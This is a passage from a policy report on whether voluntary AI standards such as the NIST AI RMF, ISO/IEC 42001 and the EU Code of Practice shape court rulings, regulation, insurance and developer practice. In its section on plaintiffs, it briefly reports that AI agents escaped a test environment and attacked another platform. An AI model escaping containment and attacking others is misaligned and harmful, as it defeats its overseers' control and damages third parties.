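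Some laws make compliance decisive. Michigan used to shield the makers of federally approved drugs from most product liability claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices. Such cases depend on what legislators or regulators intended. A voluntary framework with no binding law behind it gives a court no comparable reason to block a claim.

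Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to reach courts first as evidence, mostly through expert witnesses. They point out that judges have good reason to be cautious about these standards, because an old custom may reflect decades of accidents and corrections, while NIST and ISO wrote their AI documents before there was much comparable experience with AI.

The survey describes its sample as not comprehensive. It doesn't count how many courts admitted a standard, excluded it or treated it as decisive, so "almost never" is a judgment from reading the cases rather than a measured rate. It excludes unreported cases, and its searches would also have missed cases that settled early, perhaps because a standard made the outcome obvious. Most of the rulings it discusses concern physical equipment such as ladders, forklifts and helmets.

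The authors also used ChatGPT 5.2 Pro for much of the analysis and drafting. After people had summarised the cases and outlined the argument, the model used this material to look for further patterns and draft the sections on the cases and on AI liability. The authors then revised the draft. Their unusually full disclosure includes prompts asking the model whether it was making things up and telling it to find a false citation. At least one error remains in a footnote, which cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", a name that combines two cases the article cites correctly elsewhere.

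These problems make the survey a poor guide to how often courts take a given approach, and its account of any particular case needs checking against the ruling itself. Its main finding is much more reliable because it agrees with *The T.J. Hooper* and with legal doctrine that long predates the survey.

### The claim that courts already use the AI RMF

Fryc's review for the Future of Privacy Forum makes a much stronger claim in its opening highlights, that judges are "already using" the AI RMF and similar documents to decide what counts as reasonable care. In the body of the article, Fryc says only that courts *can* use them.

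The two rulings cited on the standard of care support the weaker version of the claim, that courts can admit a voluntary standard as evidence. *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), which concerned a child injured on a school playground, held that safety standards were admissible even though the school district had never adopted them. *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2012) allowed advisory guidelines as evidence but called them "not conclusive". Both rulings came more than a decade before NIST published the AI RMF, so they cannot show that any court has used it.

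The only ruling in Fryc's footnotes more recent than the AI RMF is from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot. Fryc cites it to show that plaintiffs are calling AI products defective.

Fryc also says that following NIST or ISO standards can be "dispositive in most strict liability cases relating to AI". Hurwitz and Lu found nearly the opposite for older technologies, and they write that courts have adopted few AI standards. Neither Fryc nor Hurwitz and Lu name a ruling that measured a company's care against the AI RMF. One may exist, since many trial court decisions attract little notice, but a claim about what courts are already doing needs at least one example.

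The closest example in Hurwitz and Lu's article is *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), which involved an engineering standard that only defines levels of driving automation and does not tell a company how to manage risk. Tesla wanted to cite the standard to show that its system required a driver's full attention. The judge refused the plaintiffs' request to exclude it, so it was part of the evidence, but it did not decide the case. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

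### What plaintiffs have relied on

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws after the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards.

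That month, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites recent incidents and company leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI in its introduction. The groups argue there that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing harm, which is a more basic objection than saying they failed to follow a framework.

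*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight coordinated suits that other states filed against OpenAI in October, with many claims similar to earlier ones against Meta. One of those states is Montana, whose critical infrastructure statute mentions the AI RMF. Texas's AI law includes a defence based on recognised frameworks, but the state sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

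Negligence is more central to private suits over suicides. Nolo's *Can AI Companies Be Held Liable for User Suicide* reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who used ChatGPT, argue that a "reasonable company exercising ordinary care" would have put users' safety first. McGuireWoods (2025) reports that the plaintiffs in the Shamblin case point to effective guardrails already in use elsewhere and say OpenAI should have warned users about psychological dependency. The guardrails argument concerns feasibility and doesn't depend on a published standard.

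A company's own promises can also serve as a standard for judging its conduct. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff wants a court to make OpenAI carry out safety measures it has publicly endorsed. Breaking a specific promise is easier to prove than neglecting a framework that let the company choose what to follow. But Hurwitz and Lu discuss a 2017 ruling on the seed company Syngenta, in which the court held that a company's alleged commitment to an industry policy did not create a legal duty to the people suing it.

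In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a federal court let an expert testify that a company had promoted its products as meeting a safety standard without testing them. The AI RMF could be admitted as evidence in the same way if a company falsely advertised that it followed the framework. Lawyers in the OpenAI cases may also introduce the AI RMF later through expert witnesses, since a complaint does not have to set out all the evidence.

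### Product liability and the Pennsylvania rule

Some plaintiffs also argue that a chatbot is a defective product. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect no matter how careful it was. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. In a design case, many courts ask whether the product's risks outweigh its usefulness, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury.

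Fryc writes that most states let jurors hear about industry standards in these cases, but the supporting sentence quoted from an earlier study refers only to "many" states. In *Jablonski v. Ford* (2011), the Illinois Supreme Court held that jurors could consider a manufacturer's compliance with regulations and industry standards but could still find it liable. California's rule is narrower. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), its Supreme Court allowed evidence of industry custom to show whether an alternative design was feasible and what it would cost, but not to show that the manufacturer had been careful.

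In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), a case about a man who fell from a scaffold, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could not introduce evidence of compliance with regulations or industry standards to show that a design was safe. The court reasoned that this evidence "diverts attention from the product's attributes" to the manufacturer's conduct and a standards body's opinion.

The rule is sensible in one respect, because a scaffold is equally dangerous whether or not its maker read the standard. It is less convincing when a standard includes a useful test of the product, such as how much weight a platform can hold, because a jury might learn something about the scaffold from the result. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no comparable test of a chatbot. A certificate shows how the company is run, so the Pennsylvania court's reasoning fits it particularly well. Even in a state with a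 more permissive rule, a judge might decide that the certificate provides too little information about the chatbot's design.

A plaintiff in Pennsylvania might therefore drop a negligence claim and sue only over the design, to keep the jury from hearing about the company's AI RMF programme. The plaintiff would first need to persuade the court that the software was a product and not a service. *Garcia* might have helped to resolve that question. In May 2025, the trial judge let key claims against Character Technologies proceed, but news reports in January 2026 said the parties had agreed to settle. If other developers also settle early, appeals courts will have few chances to rule on whether software is a product or on the role of AI standards.

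### NIST's Cybersecurity Framework

The closest precedent for the AI RMF is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, published in February 2014. It too is voluntary, divides risk management into broad functions and lets each organisation set its own targets. Courts and regulators have had more than twelve years to decide how to treat it.

After a data breach, lawyers for the affected customers routinely allege that the company failed to meet the framework, often listing its subcategories by number. These details can help make a negligence claim plausible enough to survive an early motion to dismiss, but they seldom decide the outcome. Many cases fail because customers cannot show that the breach harmed them, and many others settle before a jury can consider what reasonable security required. Although lawyers have cited the framework for years, courts have not established a general rule that a company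 is negligent if it falls short of it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has mostly relied on its own interpretation of reasonable security. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a hotel company that had been hacked three times argued that the agency had never told it what the law required. A federal appeals court disagreed, saying companies could weigh the likelihood and size of harm to consumers against the cost of better security, much as in Hand's formula. The court also said that the FTC's 2007 security guide for businesses could have helped Wyndham. The breaches happened before NIST wrote its framework.

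The FTC's settlement with Wyndham used an outside standard, the payment card industry's. If an assessor certified that Wyndham met that standard, the FTC would treat the company's security programme for card data as complying with the settlement. The standard was suitable because it has specific requirements that an assessor can check.

In 2016, FTC staff described NIST's cybersecurity framework as consistent with the agency's approach and showed how past cases fitted the framework's functions. They also wrote that a company could not really "comply" with it, because it had no specific requirements. The AI RMF has no specific requirements either.

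In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to set up a reasonable data security programme, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do. An order that simply told an AI developer to follow the AI RMF might be thrown out for the same reason.

California's attorney general chose a more specific document, a list of security controls from the Center for Internet Security. In a 2016 report on data breaches, the office said that a company that failed to adopt all the relevant controls on the list lacked reasonable security. This came much closer to defining a minimum standard, although the report does not bind courts. Some states have since given the Cybersecurity Framework a role in statutory defences.

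Public statements about the framework can also create liability. The software company SolarWinds said on its website that it followed the framework. After a major hack, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused the company of misleading investors about its security. In 2024 a federal judge allowed the fraud claim over the website statement to proceed, mainly because of what the company had said about passwords and access to its systems. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court finally decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

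The AI RMF will probably have a similar history. Lawyers will cite it often, regulators will describe it as consistent with their own views, and companies will get into trouble for exaggerating their use of it. The framework would then influence how people argue about reasonable care, but it would not define reasonable care.

### Bank examiners

Supervisors can affect what companies do long before anyone sues. Bank examiners, for example, inspect a bank's records, question its managers and ask for changes. They can do this without a statute that names a particular standard.

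US bank regulators replaced their older guidance on the risks of financial models in April 2026. The new guidance excluded generative AI and AI agents because they were too new and changing too fast, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports. The OCC covers these systems in its November framework, telling examiners to consider the possible consequences of a failure, how much the bank lets a system do by itself and how closely people oversee it. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

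The OCC does not present its supervisory framework as a standard for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, and it creates no enforceable requirements. Still, a bank that knows what an examiner may ask has good reason to prepare answers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) tells clients that the framework gives insight into what examiners may consider, including testing, human oversight and supplier management.

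This is better evidence of a regulator writing its own benchmark than of one adopting NIST's. In the executive summary, the OCC refers to its existing guidance on models and to each bank's own risk management framework, but not to the AI RMF. It also says banks need not define a separate risk appetite for SI, so a bank can apply its existing limits to these systems. Much of the subject matter overlaps with the AI RMF, and a bank could use the same records for both.

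An examiner might still use the AI RMF when judging whether a bank's testing was adequate. Outsiders would rarely find out, because bank examination reports are confidential.

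## Surveys, certificates and company frameworks as evidence of adoption

Companies may follow the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 even though no judge or bank examiner is known to have held a company to either document. If most companies did, the documents would be a benchmark in practice. The evidence of adoption comes from polls, certificates and the safety policies that AI developers publish, and it is weaker than claims of a de facto standard suggest.

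### Polls of compliance staff

The best-known figure on use of the AI RMF comes from AuditBoard, which sells audit and compliance software. It reports that 49 per cent of the organisations it surveyed are "aligning with" the framework, and that many are gravitating towards it as a de facto standard. That would be a high share for a voluntary document, but "aligning" could mean anything from working through every subcategory to borrowing a few headings. People who answer an audit software company's poll also probably know NIST's documents better than most managers do.

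Another vendor makes a stronger claim with less evidence. Hyperproof's *GRC Teams Scale AI Governance* says that ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF appear in its 2026 benchmark at levels suggesting that many organisations are "actively operationalizing AI risk, not merely discussing it". But a respondent who names a framework has not shown that anyone at the company acts on it.

ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and security staff, has less to gain from a high number, although it does sell training. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* gives the results of ISACA's 2026 poll, which drew more than 3,400 responses from people in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. Ninety per cent believed employees in their organisation used AI. Only 38 per cent reported a formal AI policy, up from 28 per cent a year earlier, and 25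 per cent said their organisation had no active policy.

These percentages cover policies, not named standards, but they are a useful check on the vendors' figures. An organisation cannot be certified against ISO/IEC 42001 without an AI policy, and the AI RMF's *govern* function also calls for written policies. If AuditBoard's respondents resembled ISACA's, at least 11 of the 49 percentage points would come from organisations that were "aligning" with the AI RMF without a formal AI policy. The two samples differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

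Schellman (2026) surveyed 525 US professionals and concluded that 74 per cent of enterprises say they are ready for an audit of their AI governance, but only 27 per cent are. If these figures are right, at least 64 per cent of those who claimed to be ready were wrong. Schellman sells these audits, so it gains if companies believe they are unprepared. Still, its result is a reason to be cautious about every other poll in this area, because they all depend on people describing their own organisation's diligence.

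Surveys would be more informative if they asked about conduct, such as whether the organisation has written down its risk tolerance, when it last tested a deployed system, and whether it has ever delayed a launch because of test results. The AI RMF recommends documenting risk tolerance and testing deployed systems, so an organisation that has done neither is not using much of the framework, even if it says it is.

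### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Certificates should be a better measure of adoption than polls, but a reliable worldwide total for ISO/IEC 42001 is hard to find. Many private companies issue them, and the total can't be inferred from a press release by one certifier or customer.

An exact count of certificates would also need careful interpretation, because each company chooses what its certificate covers. Amazon's cloud business, for example, announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 that covered four services. It would count the same as a certificate covering a single chatbot or every AI system a company runs. Knowing the scope of each certificate and what the company had to change to get it would be more useful.

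It is also too early to know how many companies will keep their certificates. ISO published the standard in December 2023, and management system certificates normally last three years, with shorter checks in between, so companies certified in 2024 will face their first full reassessment in 2027. Some may let their certificates lapse because customers never asked to see them.

### Customers, governments and insurers

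A customer can make a voluntary document compulsory for its suppliers by writing it into a contract. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, explain why a customer might want to, using a standard formula for the value of an uncertain investment:

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average return the buyer expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return (how widely it could vary), and λ is how strongly the buyer dislikes uncertainty.

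Suppose a hospital with a λ of 1.5 expects a sepsis tool to save it $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of $400,000. The tool is worth $1 million − 1.5 × $400,000 = $400,000 to the hospital. If good evidence about the tool halves the standard deviation, its value rises to $700,000. A supplier with that evidence could charge up to $300,000 more, or win the sale from a rival without it.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers the supplier's procedures, should help much less than a clinical trial. But a purchasing department can ask for a certificate more easily than it can evaluate a trial, so suppliers may need the certificate anyway. The formula also covers only the buyer's costs, so it leaves out harm to patients unless the hospital expects to pay for it or chooses to include it.

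In cybersecurity, for example, the US Department of Defense began requiring contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow a NIST publication, SP 800-171, at the end of 2017, and it still does. For companies that do not sell to the government, the same publication is only guidance. At first the department largely took contractors' word that they complied. Its inspector general found in 2019 that they were not consistently meeting the requirements, and in November 2025 the department began phasing in a certification scheme. An equally clear government contract rule naming the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 is hard to find.

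Insurers can apply similar pressure by charging more, or refusing cover, when a customer lacks certain safeguards. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite commercial property, where rising premiums led owners to install new roofs and make other improvements. Insurers who were worried about electrical fires founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, which went on to write safety standards and test products against them.

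*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls for insurers to repeat this for AI agents. It recommends that insurers consider which standards a customer has been audited against, and that reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) encourage insurers to recognise certain standards, possibly as a minimum condition of cover. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from such a market, though the contributors also include people from large insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI.

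These are proposals, and the report's account of current practice suggests that insurers are a long way from carrying them out. Most of the risk from AI agents falls under older policies that do not mention AI, and an insurer that hasn't priced a risk has little reason to ask how customers manage it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues see a significant disconnect between these findings. The two groups answered different questions, and "adequate" is less demanding than "mature", but the comparison suggests that many underwriters are not checking very hard. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses, which gives customers no incentive to adopt a standard.

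If insurers do start asking for standards, they may not choose the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. Trout and colleagues want prescriptive standards for agents and regular performance tests, partly because agents change too quickly for insurers to rely on past losses. Trout's company already has its own standard, AIUC-1. The first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1 was Schellman, which also certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

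### How frontier developers' frameworks score

The companies that build the most capable models publish their own document, usually called a frontier safety framework, describing how they will test their models for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they will add, and when they would delay or stop. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, many developers promised to publish one. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

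*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria. The criteria come from an earlier proposal to adapt risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI, not directly from the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each company received between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, with lower marks for phrases like "we may consider" than for firm promises. Anthropic's overall score of 34 per cent, for instance, is the average of its scores in the four groups, which were 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent.

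The table gives some of these scores, with each developer's status on the signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Developer | Overall score | Risk analysis | Governance | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% | Signed |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% | Signed |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% | Not listed |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% | Refused |
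| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% | Signed (Google) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% | Signed |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% | Signed |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% | Safety chapter only |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% | Not listed |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% | Not listed |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% | Not listed |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% | Signed |

The median score is 18 per cent. A company that copied the best provision from any of the 12 on each criterion would score 54 per cent. In governance it would score 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20 per cent. The researchers suggest that developers could adopt the risk officers and audit committees that banks and nuclear operators have long had, whereas nobody yet has good methods for some parts of risk analysis.

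The researchers marked only the text of each framework, against a benchmark they call aspirational, so low marks do not mean that the developers satisfy only a fifth of the AI RMF. Other raters weigh different evidence and get different results. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent, as Stelling and colleagues did, but gave Meta only 5 per cent. The researchers disclose that they work or worked at SaferAI, which helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. Readers can check the marks because the published rationale quotes the passage behind each one.

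Some of the results do bear on the AI RMF. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance in terms outsiders could verify. A developer could satisfy MAP 1.5, the AI RMF's provision on documenting risk tolerance, with a confidential document. But if the AI RMF were shaping these frameworks, one would expect its influence to show in how they define risk tolerance, and most developers use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would count as either.

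Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, which ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Amazon is one of them, although its cloud business holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for some services. Amazon's framework may leave out audits that take place, or the certified system may not cover the catastrophic risks that the framework addresses. An outsider cannot tell from the framework or the certificate which explanation is right. Anthropic promises outside reviews about once a year but limits them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that staff followed the policy without judging whether the model was safe.

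Publishing a framework also does not guarantee that a company will follow it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on risk management, describes research that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Six companies that made the Seoul promise, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, had not published a framework by the time of the study.

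### Who signed the Code of Practice

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code of Practice, Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025, the day before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The Commission's list, which it updates, names 21 companies that have signed the whole code:

- from the United States, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER
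- from elsewhere, AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta publicly refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and NVIDIA are not on the list of signatories either. Their absence is weaker evidence of opposition than Meta's statement, since some companies may not offer a model in the EU that the rules cover.

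Most of the leading Western developers have therefore accepted the code, which is a better adoption record than anyone has documented for the AI RMF. But they had a strong reason to sign, because the European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that for signatories it would focus enforcement on whether they adhered to the code, making supervision more predictable and reducing paperwork. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, so a company may have signed because it wanted the simplest way to comply with the law, not because it regarded the code as best practice.

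Signing is also a poor guide to how strong a company's published framework is. Among the 12 developers that Stelling and colleagues scored, the median was 18 per cent for the seven that signed at least the safety chapter and 16 per cent for the other five. Meta, which did not sign, scored higher than five of the seven signatories. Several of the frameworks were older than the code, so this comparison cannot measure the code's effect, but it does show that the signatories were not especially careful companies to begin with.

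The code is already used to assess companies that never signed it. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, compares the code's measures with the practices of eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud. Such comparisons can start to make the code a de facto benchmark, although companies can ignore a low grade from an advocacy group more easily than one from a customer or regulator.

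### Where capability thresholds came from

When companies conform to a document, they may have changed their practice to match it, or the drafters may have written down what leading companies were already doing. Capability thresholds are a good test case because developers adopted them recently and the main documents have clear dates. A capability threshold is a level of a model's ability, such as being able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

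| Date | Document | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | AI RMF | Stop development and deployment if risk is unacceptable |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Stronger safeguards as a model reaches set levels of capability |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Limits on releasing or developing models rated above set levels of risk |
| December 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's own criteria for acceptable risk |
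| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Measurable risk tiers based on capabilities and set in advance |

NIST first proposed the general idea that a developer should sometimes stop. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes that advice and builds on it. The profile adapts the AI RMF for developers of large models and treats setting thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks as a minimum expectation under MAP 1.5. A reader of the AI RMF could therefore arrive at the idea of setting thresholds, and this group had published the first version of its profile by the end of 2023.

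The companies do not seem to have taken that route. Their thresholds do not use NIST's vocabulary, and NIST did not tie its advice to what a model can do. Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, and developed the policy with advice from the group now called METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. xAI does call its document a "Risk Management Framework", but the phrase is common, and NIST had used it for computer security long before the AI RMF.

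The practice then moved into the public documents. At Seoul, governments and companies turned what a few developers were doing into a general promise. More than a year later, the drafters of the EU code included it in a document with legal consequences. The July 2025 update to OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) says that the company took part in the drafting. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* lists the company's Preparedness Framework among the work that OpenAI says helped set industry safety standards and inform the code. OpenAI has an obvious interest in taking credit, but the dates support its claim.

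A broader comparison had similar results. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) matched quotations from companies' documents to the code's safety measures, and separately listed the measures with fewer than three relevant quotations. A relevant quotation shows that a company had described something similar, not that it complied. But where several companies had described a measure before the code was final, they cannot have first got the idea from the code.

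The drafters also added to what they copied. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, developers typically just compared test results with capability thresholds, whereas under the code they are also expected to estimate the actual risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that companies must define their risk tiers beforehand, so they cannot relax their tolerance just before a release. Companies still choose how much risk to accept, as they do under the AI RMF, but those that sign the code must commit to their choice in advance.

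The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) will also often require signatories to match the best methods available, unless a less advanced one is enough to rule out the risk conclusively. If one developer invents a better test, its competitors may have to use it as well. Leading companies will therefore continue to shape what the code requires of other signatories.

### What companies changed after the code

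The best sign of influence in the other direction is how developers treat harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the code obliges providers of the most capable models to assess. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework but dropped it as a tracked category in April 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind was the only one of the 12 developers whose framework covered all of cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and AI-driven research. Google DeepMind had added manipulation in September 2025, two months after the code appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the code and with California's law. It covers the same four risks as the code: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control (OpenAI, 2026).

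OpenAI's case is quite persuasive evidence of the code's influence, because the company had removed manipulation from its main framework and then addressed it in a document written with the code in mind. Google DeepMind's case is less persuasive, because the company had been researching manipulation for some time and might have added it without the code.

It is harder to tell how much OpenAI changed its practices. The company says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the newer document applies relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations, so the newer document seems partly to restate existing commitments in legal terms. But OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says more plainly that the company has strengthened its approach "in line with the EU framework". In December 2025, Anthropic also published a separate compliance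 framework, which Stelling and colleagues found less comprehensive than its main policy. METR has written a template that developers can adapt. The November 2025 version (METR, 2025) uses the code's four risk categories and defines tiers by model capabilities. In the earlier version, METR offers sample wording for an unacceptable tier and notes that the code does not prescribe it. A developer could fill in a template and have a framework that fits the code without changing any of its tests.

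Some developers weakened their public promises after signing. xAI signed the safety chapter in the summer of 2025, and in its August framework it replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's September version extended its coverage to manipulation but was vaguer elsewhere. The previous version had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". The new version also allows the company to justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. If several developers reason this way, they can all become less cautious, each citing the others as justification.

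That vaguer threshold is hard to reconcile with a code that asks for measurable tiers. The company may have given the EU's AI Office more detail than it gave the public, and changes like these can also reflect lessons learned. Stelling and colleagues object mainly that xAI and Google DeepMind did not explain their changes. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, removed the company's promise to pause unilaterally, but Anthropic published its reasons, so readers could at least judge them.

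Governance will provide a clearer test because the drafters asked for measures that most developers had not described. The code requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving independent assurance that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) traces these measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a checklist for implementing them. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic had described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. If most signatories appoint such officers and set up internal audits in the next few years, while comparable companies outside the code do not, it will be much harder to argue that the code only recorded existing practice.

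Until recently companies risked little by ignoring the code. The AI Act's rules on these models became enforceable only on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessment and security practices in response. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself. Officials could then compare what a developer promised in its framework with what its staff did, which nobody outside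 the companies can do from the published documents.

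## Experiments and statistical studies of older standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for long-term studies of how much harm certified companies' AI systems cause. Researchers know more about older standards. They have compared thousands of US factories with and without certificates, and an experiment in India changed who chose and paid the auditors of industrial plants.

### How a useless certificate can look useful

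Most of these studies must deal with selection bias, which arises when the organisations that choose to do something already differ from those that don't. Imagine 200 companies that sell AI tools to hospitals. Half are careful and each have a 5 per cent chance of a serious incident each year, while the rest are careless and each have a 20 per cent chance. Eighty careful companies and 20 careless ones obtain a certificate that has no effect on how they work.

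| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Expected incidents per 100 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 80, with 4 incidents | 20, with 4 incidents | 8 |
| Not certified | 20, with 1 incident | 80, with 16 incidents | 17 |

The certified companies have fewer than half as many incidents, although the certificate does nothing to prevent them. A researcher who knew which companies were careful could compare certified and uncertified companies that were equally careful, and would find no difference. But carefulness is hard to observe, so researchers usually match companies on things they can see, such as size, industry and past record.

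The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Suppose the certificate halves a company's risk, but customers and regulators press the careless companies to get it, so that 80 careless and 20 careful companies are certified. The certified group would then expect 8.5 incidents a year and the uncertified group 8, so the certificate would look slightly harmful even though it halves risk.

### ISO 9001 and workplace injuries

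ISO 9001, the standard for quality management systems, is built much like ISO/IEC 42001. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies to study what happened to employees after a company adopted ISO 9001. Injury rates fell slightly at companies that adopted it, but the total cost of injuries did not.

The adopters were also far less likely to go out of business than the matched companies. Certification may have won them customers, but companies that were already well run or planning to expand may have been more likely to seek it. Matching can't rule this out, and the same doubt applies to the small fall in injuries.

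Toffel also worked on a study of California's workplace safety regulator, which inspects some high-hazard workplaces at random. According to Capital & Main, a news outlet, the inspected workplaces reduced their injury claims by 9.4 per cent and saved 26 per cent on workers' compensation costs over the next four years, and the researchers could not detect any harm to profits.

The two studies covered different companies, so the gap between their results is only suggestive. It is easy to explain, though, because a safety inspector looks for unguarded machines and can penalise the employer, while an ISO 9001 auditor checks whether a company follows its own quality procedures. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how a company handles risk, but is otherwise more like the ISO 9001 auditor than the inspector.

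### ISO 14001 and pollution

ISO 14001, an environmental management standard dating from 1996, is a closer parallel to ISO/IEC 42001 because it concerns harm to outsiders. It sets no emissions limits. A plant must commit to obeying environmental law, but it can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved.

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 US plants regulated under clean-air laws, of which 151 had an ISO 14001 certificate by December 2001. Regulators listed the certified plants as breaking the rules in about 11.4 per cent of months in 2000 and 2001, and the others in about 12.5 per cent. After adjusting statistically for which plants chose to certify, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or about four weeks a year.

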